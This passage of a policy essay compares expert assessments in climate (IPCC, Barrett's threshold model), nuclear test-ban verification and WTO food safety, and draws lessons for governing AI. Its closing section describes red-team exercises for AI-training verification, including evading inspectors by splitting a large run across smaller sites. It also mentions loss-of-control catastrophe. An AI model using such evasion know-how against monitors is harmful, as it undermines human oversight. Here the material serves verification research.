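Delegates also change what summaries contain. *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* (Aberystwyth University, 2024), by a scholar who has studied the IPCC for 15 years, mentions open conflict between scientists and delegates and the deletion of whole sections. In 2014 the summary on reducing emissions lost material on why emissions differ between countries because delegates could not agree on it and were short of time, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*. The material stayed in the full report, which few people read. It was sensitive because comparing countries' emissions suggests which of them should do more.

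The 2023 session produced similar disputes. Quartz, drawing on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, reports that Saudi Arabia opposed a Finnish suggestion to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and that Norway weakened language on cutting emissions. China tried to remove the statement that carbon pollution must fall by two thirds in 12 years to keep warming to 1.5°C, though it accepted the same statistics in a chart. Readers could still have found the figure in the chart, but journalists would have been less likely to quote it.

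These cases show that approval can remove politically awkward findings or make them less prominent. They don't show how often this happens, because participants and reporters mostly recount the memorable disputes. Even with approval, the tone of IPCC reports has become steadily more alarming since the first one in 1990, according to dpa, as models improved and many predictions came true sooner than scientists expected. Authors may also soften the text before approval by avoiding sentences they expect delegates to reject, which a comparison of the final draft with the approved text would not reveal.

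### From reports to treaties

The IPCC has most clearly influenced collective goals. Its first assessment appeared in 1990, and two years later governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which aims to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference" with the climate. They left "dangerous" undefined. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, they cited "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Carbon Brief credits the IPCC's fifth assessment, of 2013–14, with informing the Paris Agreement's goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C.

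Governments have found it much harder to agree on how much each country should do. President Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but President Bush rejected it in 2001. Domestic opponents objected mainly that it required no cuts from China and India, and more evidence about warming could not have answered that objection. Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own pledges. This let them agree on an ambitious goal even though, as Bosetti and colleagues found, negotiators in Paris moved only part of the way towards the climate models' forecasts. The UN Environment Programme has repeatedly said that the world's efforts fall short of what the goals require.

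India argues that the countries which grew rich by burning fossil fuels for centuries should make the biggest emissions cuts. Some industrialised countries reply that India and China are now among the largest emitters and should also make ambitious cuts. Both sides can use the same emissions figures because they disagree about how much past emissions and present poverty should count.

Disputes over duties can also arise within the science itself. Thiagarajan Jayaraman, who represents India at the IPCC, told Reuters that the models behind its emissions scenarios take too little account of rich countries' past emissions and poor countries' need to develop. He has a point, because a model designed to find the cheapest global plan will put cuts wherever they cost least, as the sulphur model did, regardless of which countries caused the problem. Even if the arithmetic is right, a delegate can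 object to including the plan in a scientific summary, where it may look like a recommendation.

### The standoff over the seventh assessment

Since 2024 governments have been unable to agree when the IPCC should publish its next three working group reports. In earlier cycles they took between seven months and just under two years to set a timetable. The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and by October 2026 they had failed to set one at six sessions in a row.

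The date matters because the second global stocktake, which governments will use to prepare their next climate targets, ends at a UN summit in November 2028. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, describes the four timetables that remained after the October session in Addis Ababa.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Reducing emissions | Ready before the summit |
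|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | The first two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | Physical science only |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

Under every option, the physical science report would be ready by May 2028. Governments disagree about the reports on impacts and on emissions cuts, which bear most directly on who needs help and who should do more.

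Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time. Kenya's IPCC representative, Patricia Nying'uro, says the faster schedule leaves developing countries too little time to do research, publish it and comment on drafts. Russia's economy ministry told Reuters that tying the reports to UN negotiations raises questions about the IPCC's independence, and that governments might use the science to advance a climate policy they had already chosen.

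Supporters of the earlier dates accuse some of these governments of stalling. Kari de Pryck, a lecturer at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there is clearly obstruction, but that some of the concerns about inclusion are legitimate. Events support her on both points. Researchers in poorer countries do find it harder to publish in time. But in Addis Ababa, Zambia suggested meeting the 2028 deadline with safeguards for developing countries, such as extra support and reviews that do not overlap (Asianet Newsable, *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions*, 2026). That proposal should have appealed to a government worried only about inclusion.

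Saudi Arabia's conduct in March 2026 also fits poorly with its stated concern. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026) reports that, on the first day of a session in Bangkok, Saudi Arabia insisted on adding the timetable to the agenda. Many small island delegations had stayed away, some because the subject was not on the provisional agenda.

Government ownership gives the IPCC's findings political weight, but it also lets a minority of governments hold up the work. Both the budget and the report timetable stalled in Addis Ababa. Delegates approved the 2027 budget in a virtual session that ended on 4 December but postponed the decision on the timetable to their March 2027 meeting in Singapore, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). The IPCC's authors have kept drafting in the meantime.

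Publication in 2028 might achieve less than either side expects. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the climate convention's secretariat, told Carbon Brief that it would put countries under much more pressure to show ambition but would not change the "fundamental calculations of interest" behind their positions. The countries asking for delay presumably want to avoid that pressure.

### The United States and the IPCC

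As Reuters reported, the United States quit the IPCC in January 2026, although the IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving. On 7 January President Trump signed a memorandum listing 66 bodies for the United States to leave as soon as possible, including the IPCC and the climate convention (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). He gave no scientific objection, only his finding that membership of these bodies was contrary to American interests.

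Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part in the IPCC. A government therefore leaves by staying away and withholding money, and a later president could rejoin by sending a delegation. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal shows that the United States had begun to disengage a year earlier. It missed the Hangzhou session in early 2025, its first absence since the IPCC began, and then the next session in Lima. NASA ended its contract for the staff who supported the working group on reducing emissions. The United States had supplied about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, but it paid nothing in 2025.

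American scientists are still taking part. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors with American affiliations across the three reports, though the US government nominated none of them. Universities and philanthropic foundations are raising money for their travel.

If the American government stays away, its officials will have no say in the wording of the next summaries, and the other delegations will have one fewer powerful country to satisfy. But the procedure binds governments through their consent, so it will have much less force over the United States, and future American negotiators will be able to point out that their government never approved the text.

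### Barrett's threshold model

The economist Scott Barrett has an explanation for why governments accept a common danger and do too little about it. Greed or short-sightedness could also be the reason, but his explanation applies even to governments that believe the science and want to avoid the catastrophe. His paper *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* considers a disaster that happens unless countries' combined restraint reaches a threshold.

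For example, suppose that ten states will each lose 20 unless their restraint adds up to 100 units, and that each unit costs the state that provides it 1. If the other nine states provide 10 units each, the last state can avoid losing 20 by spending 10, so it provides the remaining 10 units. Every state is in the same position, so none gains by cheating, and Barrett says that in such cases nature herself enforces the agreement.

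The states still have to trust one another. If the others gave nothing, a single state would have to spend 100 to save itself 20, so it would give nothing too. Negotiation helps because the states only have to coordinate on an outcome they all prefer.

If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150 units, each extra unit of restraint within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 0.2 to the state that provides the unit (1 per cent of 20) and 2 to all ten states together. The unit costs 1, so providing it benefits the group but leaves that state worse off.

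Together, the states would do best to provide 150 units of restraint, or 15 each, and avoid the disaster. If one state gave nothing while the others kept to the plan, it would save 15 units and raise the chance of disaster to 15 per cent, an expected loss of 3, so it would be 12 units better off. All ten states have the same incentive, so none provides any restraint and the disaster is certain. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than if they had cooperated.

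| Where the threshold may lie | Value of one more unit to its provider | Value to all ten | Does a state give its share if the others do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 150 | 0.2 | 2 | No |
| 75 to 125 | 0.4 | 4 | No |
| 90 to 110 | 1 | 10 | It makes no difference to the state |
| 95 to 105 | 2 | 20 | Yes |

The incentive to cooperate returns only when the range is narrower than 20 units. Narrowing it from 100 units to 50 would be a considerable scientific advance but would not change how any state behaves.

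The critical width depends on how bad the disaster would be. If each state expected to lose more than 100, one more unit would be worth more than 1 to its provider even if the threshold could lie anywhere between 50 and 150. Evidence that a danger is worse than governments had thought can therefore have the same effect as evidence about where it begins.

Knowing the threshold also doesn't settle who should do what. In the example, five states could give 19 units each and the other five only 1. The total would still be 100, and each state would rather contribute its share than lose 20. Equal shares are the obvious choice for Barrett's states because they are identical. India and the United States differ, so they could both accept the figure of 100 and argue for years about how to divide it.

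### Testing the model with students

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played a game in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of its four versions, and were not told that it was about climate change.

Each student had €11 to buy up to 20 poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips to reach the threshold, every member lost money (€15 in the basic version). Each student first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. After seeing everyone's proposals and pledges, the students decided how much to contribute.

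When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. Each of the other two failed because one player gave much less than promised. In a second version, the students knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. This uncertainty did no harm, and all ten groups succeeded.

Every group failed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and also when both the threshold and the size of the loss were uncertain. Four of these 20 groups had bought enough chips for a 7 to 20 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, but the computerised wheel picked a threshold that was too high for each of them.

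The students who faced an uncertain threshold proposed an average target of about 166 chips, against about 150 in the other groups, and pledged slightly more each. But they bought fewer chips than those groups, under 80 per group. Around four in five gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent of the students who knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg saw a parallel in the Copenhagen Accord, in which governments endorsed the 2°C limit and offered voluntary cuts too small to meet it.

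Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point at which cooperation resumes. Each €1 chip cost its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent return. Dividing the €15 loss by 95 cents gives 15.8, so the theory predicted that cooperation would succeed if the range was narrower than about 16 chips.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
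|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 (one had a 7% chance) | 18% |

Cooperation mostly survived when the students knew the threshold to within about 3 per cent either way, but collapsed when they knew it to within about 7 per cent. The figures in the first and last rows match the 2012 figures exactly, so they probably come from the same games rather than from a replication. If so, the evidence on narrow ranges comes from 30 groups of students at one university.

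The climate research that Barrett and Dannenberg cite puts a critical threshold for the polar ice sheets somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. When they roughly apply the model, countries could recognise 350 as the best limit for all of them and still let the concentration pass 550. They don't expect early warning signals to solve the problem, because these may fail, give false alarms or arrive so late that few immediate options remain besides adaptation and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate).

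### How far the experiments apply to governments

The games left out much of what governments can do. The students played for real only once and could not reward, punish or exclude anyone, whereas governments meet repeatedly and can link one agreement to another.

Players facing an uncertain threshold also cooperated more than the theory predicted. It predicted that self-interested players would buy no chips, but more than a third bought exactly the ten cheap ones. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later review and experiment, adds that groups cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. Warnings of "dangerous" climate change may therefore have led governments to do more than they otherwise would have, though not enough.

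Barrett and Dannenberg recommend designing treaties that change the incentives. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. In the example with ten states, a state gains 12 by giving nothing while the others give 15 each, so losing trade worth more than 12 would make giving nothing a net loss. Technical standards can also help if each country gains more from adopting them when more countries have done so, as happened with rules to limit oil releases from tankers. Neither remedy requires scientists to find the threshold, though governments would still have to agree that the problem was worth a trade dispute.

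### AI without a known threshold

Nobody has located a threshold for catastrophic AI risk, and researchers dispute whether regulatory cutoffs such as 10²⁶ training operations are a good guide to danger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains why the risk-modeling methods used for nuclear reactors and aircraft do not transfer easily to AI. Engineers in those industries can list most of the ways a system might fail and estimate how likely each is. General-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, where nobody can make such a list in advance.

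The students at least knew that every value in the range was equally likely. In related experiments, players cooperated least when they did not know the odds either, and governments are in that position on AI.

If AI resembles the model, an assessment that halved the uncertainty would improve everyone's understanding but might not change what governments do. They would endorse a common goal, make generous pledges and fall short of them. The cheap chips suggest that they would still adopt inexpensive measures, such as reporting incidents, more readily than a costly pause. Assessors might therefore influence governments more by studying how to make restraint cheaper and easier to verify than by estimating more precisely where the danger starts.

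The analogy is imperfect because AI's threshold depends partly on what people do. Better safeguards could make more capable systems safe to build, while more efficient training lets developers reach a given capability with less computing power. An assessment body would have to keep updating its estimate of the threshold, but governments could also fund research to move it in their favour. Some dangers may have no threshold at all. Fraud and cyberattacks could become steadily more common as models improve, and then even a little restraint would help.

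Rivalry makes cooperation on AI harder. In the model, a state that holds back its contribution saves money but gains no power over the others. But a government that kept building AI while its rival stopped could gain a military or economic lead, so the rival's restraint might make that government more eager to continue.

In the model, all states also expect the same loss. Suppose the threshold is known to be 100, but one of the ten states expects to lose only 5 if it is missed. That state will not contribute 10, however precisely scientists have located the threshold. With greenhouse gases, the other nine could make up the difference by contributing about 11 each, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from. But if a single developer's system could cause a catastrophe through loss of control, extra restraint in nine countries would not make a dangerous system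 in the tenth any safer. Every state able to build such a system would have to hold back, including those that doubted the danger.

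## Nuclear testing and food safety: expert findings among rivals

States that jointly restrain themselves need a way to know that their rivals are doing the same. During the Cold War, scientists from hostile countries spent decades working out how to detect a secret nuclear test. In food safety, international trade law requires governments to justify restrictions with science. Governments began with opposed premises in both fields, but expert findings had quite different effects in each.

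### The 1958 Conference of Experts

In the mid-1950s, fear of radioactive fallout made a ban on nuclear tests popular, but the two superpowers disagreed about how to reach one. The American government wanted a control system first because it feared that a closed society could test in secret. The Soviet government wanted the ban first and suspected that foreign inspectors would be spies. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how President Eisenhower insisted in April 1958 that scientists agree on a monitoring system before any political talks. Khrushchev objected that technical experts could not solve political problems, but accepted a month later.

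Scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the oceans. Underground tests were much harder to identify, because explosions and earthquakes both send seismic waves through the Earth. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier (equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT). To distinguish explosions from earthquakes, they relied on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards, so the first wave should lift the ground at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should lower it at some of them.

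The number of control posts depended on how small a test the system had to identify. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the two sides agreed on a number. Soviet delegates proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650. The head of the British delegation then designed a system of 160 to 170 posts that would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more, and both sides accepted it.

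The Soviet scientists also made concessions beyond the number of posts. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account from the CIA's archives, Scoville recalls that they had claimed that the sound of an explosion in the air could be detected at very long ranges. Three Western scientists analysed more than 200 measurements overnight and showed that the ranges were much shorter, and the Soviets accepted the correction. They also agreed to flights over their territory to collect radioactive debris, in Soviet aircraft with foreign observers on board. Scoville gives only the Western side, but these concessions suggest that evidence could persuade the Soviet experts when their government wanted an agreement.

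The experts expected between 20 and 100 events a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton test. Each inspection team might have to search 40 to 80 square miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*. The Western delegates wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, while the Soviets wanted a control commission to decide whether to inspect, with a veto for every member. The conference ended without resolving the dispute.

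### How the agreement came apart

In October 1958 the United States carried out several more underground tests in a series called Hardtack II. American officials told the Soviets in January 1959 that the agreed system would identify 90 per cent of events only at about 20 kilotons or more. Soon afterwards, physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, suggested that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. In theory, this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a one-kiloton one.

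Experts from the two sides met again in November and December 1959 and could not agree on what the new data meant. They fitted different formulas to the relation between a test's yield in kilotons, *Y*, and its seismic magnitude, *M*:

American experts: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet experts: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a one-kiloton test, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. Because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, this difference greatly changed the estimated number of earthquakes larger than such a test. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year, and the Soviets eventually estimated 3,000. The formulas give the same result at about 45 kilotons, so the dispute was about small explosions.

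Much of the difference came from decisions about which measurements to trust. The Soviets left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the test, where the structure of the Earth weakens the signal. The Americans kept them and accused the Soviets of statistical tricks. According to Barth, every scientist's position matched his nationality, with no Soviet defending the American seismograph and no American criticising it. Barth found no evidence in the official records that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments or that the Americans had instructions to disagree.

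National loyalty doesn't fully explain the experts' positions. Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported a test ban, presented the muffling theory with Albert Latter, who opposed one. Bethe defended the theory even though it weakened the case for a ban. But the uncertainty was large enough that honest experts could reach the conclusions that suited their governments.

The Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, treated the 1958 report as binding and dismissed the new data as mere "views". Once a deal depends on a shared factual baseline, its supporters have a reason to resist new evidence and its doubters have a reason to look for it. The American government also had its own motives. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records officials discussing both the new data and how a breakdown would look. One view was that a break over controls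 would be better for public relations than one over disarmament.

### What later measurements showed

The American experts had been much too pessimistic. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton tests. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists had found the true number was about zero.

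Both formulas were also wrong. Later research put the magnitude of a typical one-kiloton test at 3.92 in Nevada, almost exactly halfway between the American and Soviet figures. At the main Soviet test site it was 4.45, higher than the Soviet figure. Scientists have changed how they calculate magnitudes since then, so the comparison is rough, but the Soviets seem to have been closer on the tests that Western governments most wanted to detect. Muffling also proved difficult in practice. The Americans planned to spend $3.2 million on a cavity for a small experimental shot, and by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it.

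Seismologists learned to distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing two kinds of waves. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake produces much larger surface waves. By the late 1960s, this method had brought monitoring up to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. In the Congressional Record of 1973, a senator described this progress and noted that the United States had always insisted on on-site inspection.

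By then the superpowers had long since settled for a partial ban. In early 1963 Kennedy was asking for eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory and Khrushchev was offering two or three. That July they gave up on a comprehensive ban and agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Limited Test Ban Treaty had no inspections or control posts, because each country could detect such tests from abroad. Over the next three decades, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. America's military chiefs had supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continued, which suggests that doubts about detection were not the only obstacle to a full ban.

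### The Group of Scientific Experts

In 1973, after another meeting of experts in Geneva, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) gives a member's account of the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), which the main disarmament conference created in July 1976. In the first two years, its members came from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, both German states, India and Pakistan, among others. According to the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR, governments appointed them.

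The Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts had the narrow task of specifying a worldwide network of stations, the links for exchanging their data and the centres that would analyse it. Nobody asked the group whether countries should stop testing or how many inspections would be enough. It kept meeting through the tense early 1980s, and its members unanimously adopted its *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament* in 1984.

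The experts also tested their designs. In 1984, stations exchanged simple measurements, such as a seismic wave's arrival time, mostly over weather services' channels. In 1991, they sent complete recordings to experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. A third trial, begun in 1995, tested a prototype of a single international centre. Most of the signals came from natural earthquakes, so countries could test the system without revealing anything about their weapons.

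Negotiations for a comprehensive treaty began in January 1994. Under the mandate quoted by the Acronym Institute, negotiators were to take the group's work into account. The negotiators adopted a seismic network much like the one used in the trials.

| Design | Size | Expected capability |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal, 1958 | 100–110 posts, plus existing seismic stations | Meant to cover tests down to 1 kiloton |
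| American calculation, 1958 | About 650 stations | Identifies 90% of events of 1 kiloton or more |
| System agreed in Geneva, 1958 | 160–170 land posts and about 10 ships | Identifies 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more |
| The same system, American estimate of 1959 | Unchanged | Identifies 90% only from about 20 kilotons |
| Third trial, as planned in 1994 | 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations | Prototype for a treaty system |
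| Comprehensive treaty, 1996 | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations | Detects events of about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America |

A magnitude of 3.25 in Nevada rock would correspond to roughly 0.15 kilotons, if the later formula holds for explosions that small. A larger test could go undetected if it were muffled.

This is one of the clearest cases of experts shaping an agreement, because their design became part of a treaty. They deserve less credit for the decision to negotiate it, since the talks began only after they had been meeting for more than 17 years and the Cold War had ended. Their preparation saved the negotiators from spending years repeating the arguments of 1959.

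### The treaty since 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. The Geneva conference could adopt texts only by consensus, which it failed to reach in August 1996. Supporters therefore took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September (IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026)).

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. According to the Arabic news site Alnilin, opponents doubted that the monitoring system could catch every violation and wanted to be sure that American weapons would keep working. A better seismic network could address the doubts about monitoring, but not the concern about the weapons' reliability.

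The treaty is not in force because all 44 countries with nuclear weapons or the potential to build them must ratify it first, and nine have not. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not. Russia, the ninth, revoked its ratification in 2023 to put itself on the same footing as the United States.

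The monitoring system works anyway. More than 90 per cent of its 337 planned facilities are in service, according to Kommersant. Countries have carried out fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. The network is only part of the reason, since most nuclear powers observe voluntary moratoriums. It also has not ended suspicion. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume testing because Russia and China were testing in secret, which both deny.

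### Detecting a test and deciding to disarm

A seismologist can estimate how likely a network is to detect a nuclear test, but a government has to decide whether that likelihood is high enough. Richards and Zavales see these two tasks confused in the earliest American study, in which a panel of technical experts judged both what monitoring could achieve and whether the risks of a test ban were acceptable.

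The American proposal of 1960 would have let inspectors visit about 30 per cent of unidentified events. If they chose at random, a cheater whose test looked like an ambiguous earthquake would have a 70 per cent chance of avoiding inspection. After five such tests, the chance of having avoided it every time would fall to about 17 per cent (0.7 to the power of five). Governments that agreed on all these figures could still want different treaties. One that thought a single secret test could change the balance of power would reject those odds, while one that thought a rival needed a long series of tests might accept them.

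Solving the detection problem therefore removes one reason, or one excuse, for refusing to disarm, but leaves the others in place.

### Risk assessment as a legal test

The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses legal rules to try to tie food safety policy to science. Its Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, which took effect with the WTO itself in January 1995, lets each member choose how much to protect human, animal and plant health. But a member that restricts imports to protect health must base the restriction on a risk assessment, and may not keep it without sufficient scientific evidence. If the evidence is insufficient, a member can restrict a product provisionally, but it must seek more information and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

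WTO members that follow an international standard are presumed to be acting lawfully, while those that set stricter rules need a scientific justification. Food standards come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization (WHO) founded in the early 1960s. Their joint expert committee estimates how much of a substance a person can safely consume every day and recommends limits on residues in food. Governments then adopt or reject the limits, by majority vote if they cannot reach consensus. Unlike the delegates who approve IPCC summaries, they do not rewrite the experts' evaluation.

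This system made scientific findings much more consequential, and so gave governments more reason to fight over them.

### The beef hormone dispute

American farmers use growth hormones to produce beef more cheaply. Many Europeans turned against the practice after 1980, when Italian authorities found a synthetic hormone in baby food made from veal. The European Community banned hormones for growth promotion and, from 1989, imports of treated beef. In the late 1980s, FAO and WHO experts concluded that five of the six hormones at issue were safe if farmers used them properly.

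Governments on the Codex Commission declined to adopt limits on that basis in 1991. In July 1995 they adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The experts had not changed their conclusion, but the WTO agreement had come into force, so exporting countries could now use a Codex limit in a trade dispute.

The United States and Canada challenged the European ban, and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against it in January 1998. Under the ruling, governments could rely on a respected minority of scientists and consider the danger that farmers would misuse the hormones, but their evidence had to concern the specific risk in question. One expert had estimated that hormone residues in meat might cause one case of breast cancer for every million women. The judges found this insufficient because he had not studied residues in meat specifically.

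The EU had also invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before the science is certain. The judges accepted that the agreement reflects this idea, particularly in the clause on provisional restrictions, but would not let it replace the duty to assess the risk. Gaps in the research favour the seller if a government needs evidence of risk before it restricts a product, but favour a ban if the seller must show that the product is safe. WTO law is closer to requiring evidence of risk, though it falls well short of requiring proof that anyone has been harmed.

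The EU did not lift its ban. In 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to impose tariffs on up to $116.8 million of European trade a year, and Canada on C$11.3 million. The EU commissioned 17 studies and passed a new law in 2003 that permanently banned one hormone, oestradiol, on the ground that it causes cancer, and provisionally banned the other five. The policy was almost the same as before, but the EU had rewritten its reasons to fit the agreement.

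When a WTO panel examined the new law, it consulted two scientists who had worked on the FAO and WHO's evaluations of the hormones. In 2008 the Appellate Body found this unfair to the EU, because the panel was asking the scientists to judge criticism of their own committee's work. The Appellate Body reversed the panel's main findings but could not decide whether the new ban was legal.

The two sides then made a deal. From 2009 the EU admitted a duty-free quota of high-quality beef from untreated cattle, initially 20,000 tonnes a year and later 45,000, and the United States withdrew its tariffs in stages. The deal gave American ranchers a market without requiring the EU to lift its ban or either government to change its mind about hormones.

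A simpler explanation for the ban than protectionism is that many Europeans saw no reason to accept even a very small risk for the sake of cheaper beef, a view that further studies of the risk could hardly change. European leaders may also have wanted to protect their farmers, as the Americans suspected, but the Appellate Body did not find that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade, and a protectionist government would have had little reason to ban the hormones at home as well.

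### The ractopamine vote

The same argument arose again over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner. FAO and WHO experts set the acceptable daily intake at up to 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 micrograms for a 60-kilogram person. They recommended a limit of 10 micrograms per kilogram of meat, so 300 grams of pork at the limit would contain only 3 micrograms.

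The EU's food safety agency objected in 2009 that the evidence on effects in people came from a study of just six healthy volunteers. China pointed out that its people eat pig lungs and other organs that the experts had not considered. The experts examined Chinese data on this and stood by their recommendation in 2010. China had raised a question that evidence could answer, but it still did not vote in favor after the experts answered it.

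In July 2012 the Codex Commission adopted the ractopamine limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. The EU and China kept their bans. Many American producers later stopped using the drug so that they could sell to China, which changed farming more than the vote had. The two-vote margin also added little to the standard's authority, and governments that had lost could reasonably describe it as a political decision, even though the experts' advice had stayed the same throughout.

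### What made the difference

| | Talks of 1958–59 | Group of Scientific Experts | Hormones and ractopamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evidence could settle | How small a test a network could identify | How to collect and share seismic data | How much residue people could safely eat |
| Who chose the experts | Governments | Governments | FAO and WHO |
| Who wanted the answer | Both sides in 1958, but on different terms | Most governments, since they all wanted to detect others' tests | Mainly exporting countries |
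| What remained in dispute | Inspections and acceptable risk | Whether to stop testing | Whether to accept a small risk for cheaper meat |

Independence from governments does not explain why governments accepted some expert findings and rejected others. The food safety experts were the most independent, yet the EU rejected their conclusions. Governments chose the members of the Group of Scientific Experts and accepted much of their work. Government control may even have helped, because each country's own seismologists could check the data and vouch for the result at home. But governments had also chosen the experts who quarrelled in 1959.

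Part of the group's advantage was that its work had little immediate effect. No treaty was in prospect for most of the group's existence, so a successful trial did not commit anyone to stop testing. By contrast, a change in one formula in 1959 could decide whether a ban looked possible, and the EU could lose its hormone policy if the hormones were found safe. The group's members also had years to test their claims, whereas the experts of 1959 had a few weeks and a handful of explosions to work with.

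The experts succeeded mostly where they avoided the real conflict, but their work was still useful. When governments finally wanted a ban, they had a tested way to monitor it. A conditional commitment similarly needs a trigger that both sides already trust.

### Limits of the nuclear analogy for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that they consistently stress the differences between the two technologies. AI is a general-purpose technology made largely of software, private companies dominate its development, and it changes quickly. Governments also lack a shared sense of danger about AI like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. But Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because it shows which policies would not work for AI.

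A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, so a rival can detect it without permission, but training a dangerous AI model produces no comparable signal. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and need advanced chips, but outside observers cannot easily tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one. Monitors would need access to the buildings, the chips or the company's records, which raises the Soviet objection to inspectors again. Chips are also harder to detect than radioactive material, and controls on them do little about models whose weights are already public.

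One of the works Hatz reviewed argues, more optimistically, that countries could make AI agreements no harder to verify than the nuclear agreements inspectors have monitored successfully, if they concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. The history of the test ban gives some support for developing methods early. In 1959 leading experts told politicians that monitoring was much harder than it proved to be, mainly because the experts had so little data. Claims that nobody could verify an AI agreement may be equally premature, though AI could also be harder to monitor than experts expect.

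An AI version of the Group of Scientific Experts could begin with exercises that reveal no secrets. Just as the seismologists practised on earthquakes, American and Chinese researchers could practise on harmless training runs or public models. They could measure how often inspectors miss a hidden run or mistake an ordinary one for a violation. One side could also play the cheater, as the Americans did on paper with their underground cavity. It could, for instance, split a large run between several smaller sites.

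Unlike the seismologists, such a group would need to revise its findings regularly. Seismic waves travel through the Earth as they did in 1976, but new training methods could make an AI monitoring system obsolete within a few years. The group would also need both governments to want to know whether monitoring works. A government that intends to keep building AI may prefer to leave the question open, because uncertainty gives it a respectable reason to refuse an agreement.

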